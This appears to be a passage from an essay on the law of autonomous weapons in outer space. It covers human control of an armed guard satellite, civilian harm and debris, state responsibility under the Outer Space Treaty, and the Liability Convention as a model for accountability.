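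In a hypothetical case, an army stations a small armed "guard" satellite beside one of its reconnaissance satellites in low orbit. The guard watches for approaching objects and can jam, push or destroy them. The table shows what the main forms of control would require.

| Form of control | What it needs in orbit | What happens during a gap in contact |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | A link, current tracking data and time to decide | The guard must hold back |
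| A person can veto each attack | The same, for as long as the guard is armed | The veto is lost unless the guard disarms itself |
| People set limits beforehand | Good forecasts of what will pass nearby, and when | The limits still apply |
| Programming alone | Nothing further | Nothing changes |

Approval is more practical than the closing speeds suggest. To inspect or grab the reconnaissance satellite, a spacecraft must first match its orbit. It then approaches slowly, often over hours, so an operator has time to study it, ask its owner what it is doing and decide. Satellites in geostationary orbit stay above the same part of the Earth and move slowly relative to their neighbours. An operator can therefore keep continuous contact with a weapon at an altitude of 36,000 kilometres more easily than with one at 500 kilometres.

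A missile fired from the ground is harder to handle because it can reach a low orbit within minutes and arrives at several kilometres a second, perhaps while the guard is out of contact. As with the ship's gun, people can let the guard act alone, but only against objects on a collision course within a certain distance. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defence against incoming missiles would cover this, provided that someone supervised the guard.

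Limits set beforehand also work unusually well in space, because orbits follow known laws and tracking networks can often forecast close approaches days ahead. A commander on land cannot know who will walk into a valley in the next hour, but the guard's commander can obtain a list of most of the larger objects that will pass near it and exclude crewed stations by name. The forecasts become less reliable when other satellites also move by themselves. According to Ormsbee, SpaceX's satellites made tens of thousands of autonomous manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the first half of 2024, and the American research programme Blackjack showed that satellites could respond to possible threats without human intervention.

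Automated satellite maneuvers have already made one of the Outer Space Treaty's open terms hard to apply. Article IX requires "appropriate international consultations" before an activity that might cause harmful interference with other states' activities. In 2021, a Starlink satellite came dangerously close to a OneWeb satellite, and China moved its space station twice to avoid Starlink satellites. Ormsbee argues that the drafters assumed operators would have time to talk, and that software that changes an orbit in a split second leaves no time for this. He would let the machines consult each other instantly.

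Machines can exchange planned paths, but states could also consult in advance about how their avoidance software behaves, so that they discuss the program once instead of every manoeuvre. Control at the planning stage for weapons relies on the same idea. In both cases, the weakness is that nobody has considered the particular situation when it arises.

### What a mistake in orbit would harm

Usually only around ten people are in orbit, nearly all of them on two space stations. An autonomous weapon there would seldom have to distinguish a fighter from a civilian or recognise someone surrendering. The arguments from dignity and mercy have little force when the target is an uncrewed satellite.

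*Humanity on the final frontier*, an article on humanitarian law in space, identifies the distinction between civilian objects and military objectives as one of the main challenges there, partly because commercial space systems have grown. A single communications satellite may carry both an army's orders and a hospital's telephone calls. An autonomous weapon could identify the satellite perfectly and still be unable to determine whether it was a lawful target. The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature would exclude most such satellites, so the rule might restrict armies more in orbit than on land.

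Proportionality is harder to judge too. Navigation satellites guide artillery, but they also guide ambulances and supply the time signals that banks and power grids depend on. Destroying one might hurt nobody nearby and still contribute to deaths in several countries. As on land, someone would have to decide how much of that harm would be justified.

Debris makes the effects harder to limit. In a 2007 test, a Chinese missile hit its intended target, one of China's own old satellites, but the collision left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, many of which are still in orbit. A commander can therefore have full control over the target and almost none over the consequences, which may last for decades and endanger every country's satellites, including those of her own country. The requirement to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects would address this problem better than a requirement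 to approve each target. It would favour jamming, which stops when the transmitter is switched off, over anything that breaks a satellite apart.

States have made some progress on limiting anti-satellite tests. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on states not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. The resolution is not binding and covers only tests, not use in war.

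Another reason to want a person to decide, even where no civilians are nearby, is that some satellites warn of nuclear attack. If an autonomous guard disabled one by mistake, its owner might conclude that missiles were about to follow. Muszyński-Sulima describes how the infrared sensors on the first American warning satellites, called Midas, often registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. At that time, people had to decide what a signal meant before anyone acted on it. Before a guard disables such a satellite, a few minutes' delay for human approval could be very valuable, even if the machine were usually right.

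### When a state answers for its machines

Massingham and Stephens (2022), in *Autonomous Systems, Private Actors, Outer Space and War*, examine who is accountable when autonomous systems cause harm in space. Their concern is that Article VI may make states answerable too easily. The argument, as they set it out in Massingham and Stephens, in *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war*, a short summary of the article, runs as follows:

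1. International law normally treats a private group's use of force as a state's act only if the state had effective control over it.
2. Article VI makes a state responsible for all its national activities in space, including those of companies, without requiring that level of control.
3. Autonomous spacecraft will malfunction from time to time, and some will damage other states' satellites.
4. Read literally, the treaty could then mean that a state had used force, or even started an armed conflict, though nobody in its government intended or knew about the damage.

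Massingham and Stephens think this result is perverse and suggest that an exception for mistakes might avoid it. A commentary published by the ICRC holds that humanitarian law does not apply to situations that result from a mistake, even if the state is responsible for them. This exception might cover a satellite that goes "haywire", but it is unclear whether a state can plead a mistake if it launched the satellite without a fail-safe or never considered that the software might cause damage. Massingham and Stephens found no state practice on how to attribute an autonomous act by a space object.

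The proposed solution seems sound if three possible consequences are kept separate: a state may owe compensation for a collision, may have broken its duty to supervise a company, or may have begun a war. A low threshold for holding the state responsible is sensible for compensation, because the victim had no part in the accident. It is also defensible for poor supervision. It would be dangerous for war, and Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does not turn every accident into an attack by making states responsible for national activities. However, the other state must decide how to respond before it knows whether the collision was an accident.

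Massingham and Stephens recommend that states assess autonomous spacecraft closely before launch, even if no formal weapons review is required. They also propose stricter national laws, talks between armed forces on safe zones and on how to read each other's intentions, and some form of collective or "team" responsibility. Safe zones are the most practical of these proposals. If two states agreed that no uninvited spacecraft would come within 50 kilometres of a warning satellite, a guard spacecraft could apply a simple limit and both sides would know what a violation meant.

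Progress on binding rules has been slow, and several lawyers prefer smaller steps. *Humanity on the final frontier* recommends non-binding norms, while Simonen (2026) suggests that states begin with soft law and clarify the limits of self-defence. The Woomera Manual of 2024, written by independent experts, sets out how existing law applies to military space operations (discussed with Stephens in *The Woomera Manual on the International Law of Military Space Operations*, an episode of the podcast Law and the Future of War). At the United Nations, two rival groups on space security had divided states, and the General Assembly replaced them with a single working group due to run until 2028.

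### Borrowing the rules on liability

Lee proposes a treaty on autonomous weapons modelled on the Outer Space Treaty. It would define the weapons, limit their spread, make states responsible for private developers and include a liability clause like Article VII. Under that article, a state that launches an object is liable for the damage the object does to other states and their people. He hopes this would close the accountability gap.

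The Liability Convention of 1972 develops Article VII in detail. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is "absolutely liable", so the victim's state does not have to prove fault. If one satellite damages another in space, the launching state is liable only if it or someone it answers for was at fault. The distinction makes sense because states that operate in orbit have accepted some risk, while people on the ground have not.

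Suppose an autonomous weapon misidentifies three farmers as soldiers and kills them. Under absolute liability, their state would need to show only that the weapon killed them. It would not need to show whether the cause was the commander's judgement, a software fault or a bad sensor, which is the hardest part for outsiders to prove. Crootof's proposal for "war torts" has a similar purpose.

The convention has led to compensation, at least in effect. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. The fault rule has a weaker record. No public ruling on fault followed the 2009 collision between a dead Russian satellite and a working American one.

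Several features of the convention would disappoint the farmers' families:

- It does not cover damage to the launching state's own nationals. A government that used an autonomous weapon in a civil war would owe its citizens nothing under such a rule.
- Only states can claim, and they do so through diplomatic channels. States without diplomatic relations can ask another state or the United Nations Secretary-General to help, but a government at war may have other priorities.
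- If negotiations fail, a claims commission can decide the case, but its award is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound.
- The convention lets victims sue in national courts instead. Lee himself expects immunity to defeat most such suits against armed forces, so his treaty would need to remove that immunity before it could give victims the remedy he wants.

A more basic problem is that weapons, unlike satellites, are meant to hit people. Humanitarian law permits some civilian deaths if they are not excessive. Absolute liability would make a state pay for those deaths when an autonomous weapon caused them but not when artillery did. States could justify the difference on the ground that autonomous weapons are less predictable, or they could limit the rule to attacks on the wrong target. The second option is easier to reconcile with existing law, but the victims' state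 would then have to prove what the intended target was.

Liability also does not ensure human control. It would give an army a reason to be careful, though a rich army might prefer to pay for its mistakes, and it would not require that a person be able to approve or stop an attack.

### Where the comparison fails

The United States and the Soviet Union largely made the rules on military satellites, and each could see that it would benefit if the other had satellites too. Satellite photographs made both less likely to overestimate the enemy and strike first. Autonomous weapons, except perhaps defensive ones, offer no such shared benefit. Dozens of states and many companies can build them, so an agreement between Washington and Moscow would no longer be enough to regulate them.

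A satellite that takes photographs also does no direct harm. States could let practice develop for a few years while the law was unclear, and nobody died as a result. If states let practice settle how much control a commander needs over a weapon in a town, early mistakes will harm people there.

The open terms in the two fields also have different users. Ministries apply "peaceful purposes" when they plan satellites over many years, and they can consult their lawyers as often as they like. An officer applying "human control" may have only a minute to act. Space law therefore shows that states can live with an undefined term for decades, but it does not show that soldiers can use one.

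The last difference is how much other states can observe. Governments and even amateurs can track a satellite, so other states usually know that it exists, where it is and roughly when it moves. Nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone's operator or its software chose the target, because the same aircraft can work either way and a software update can quickly switch it between the two. The Soviet Union could watch American satellites pass overhead and decide to tolerate them, but a state whose soldiers die in a drone attack may never learn whether there was an autonomous weapon to object to.
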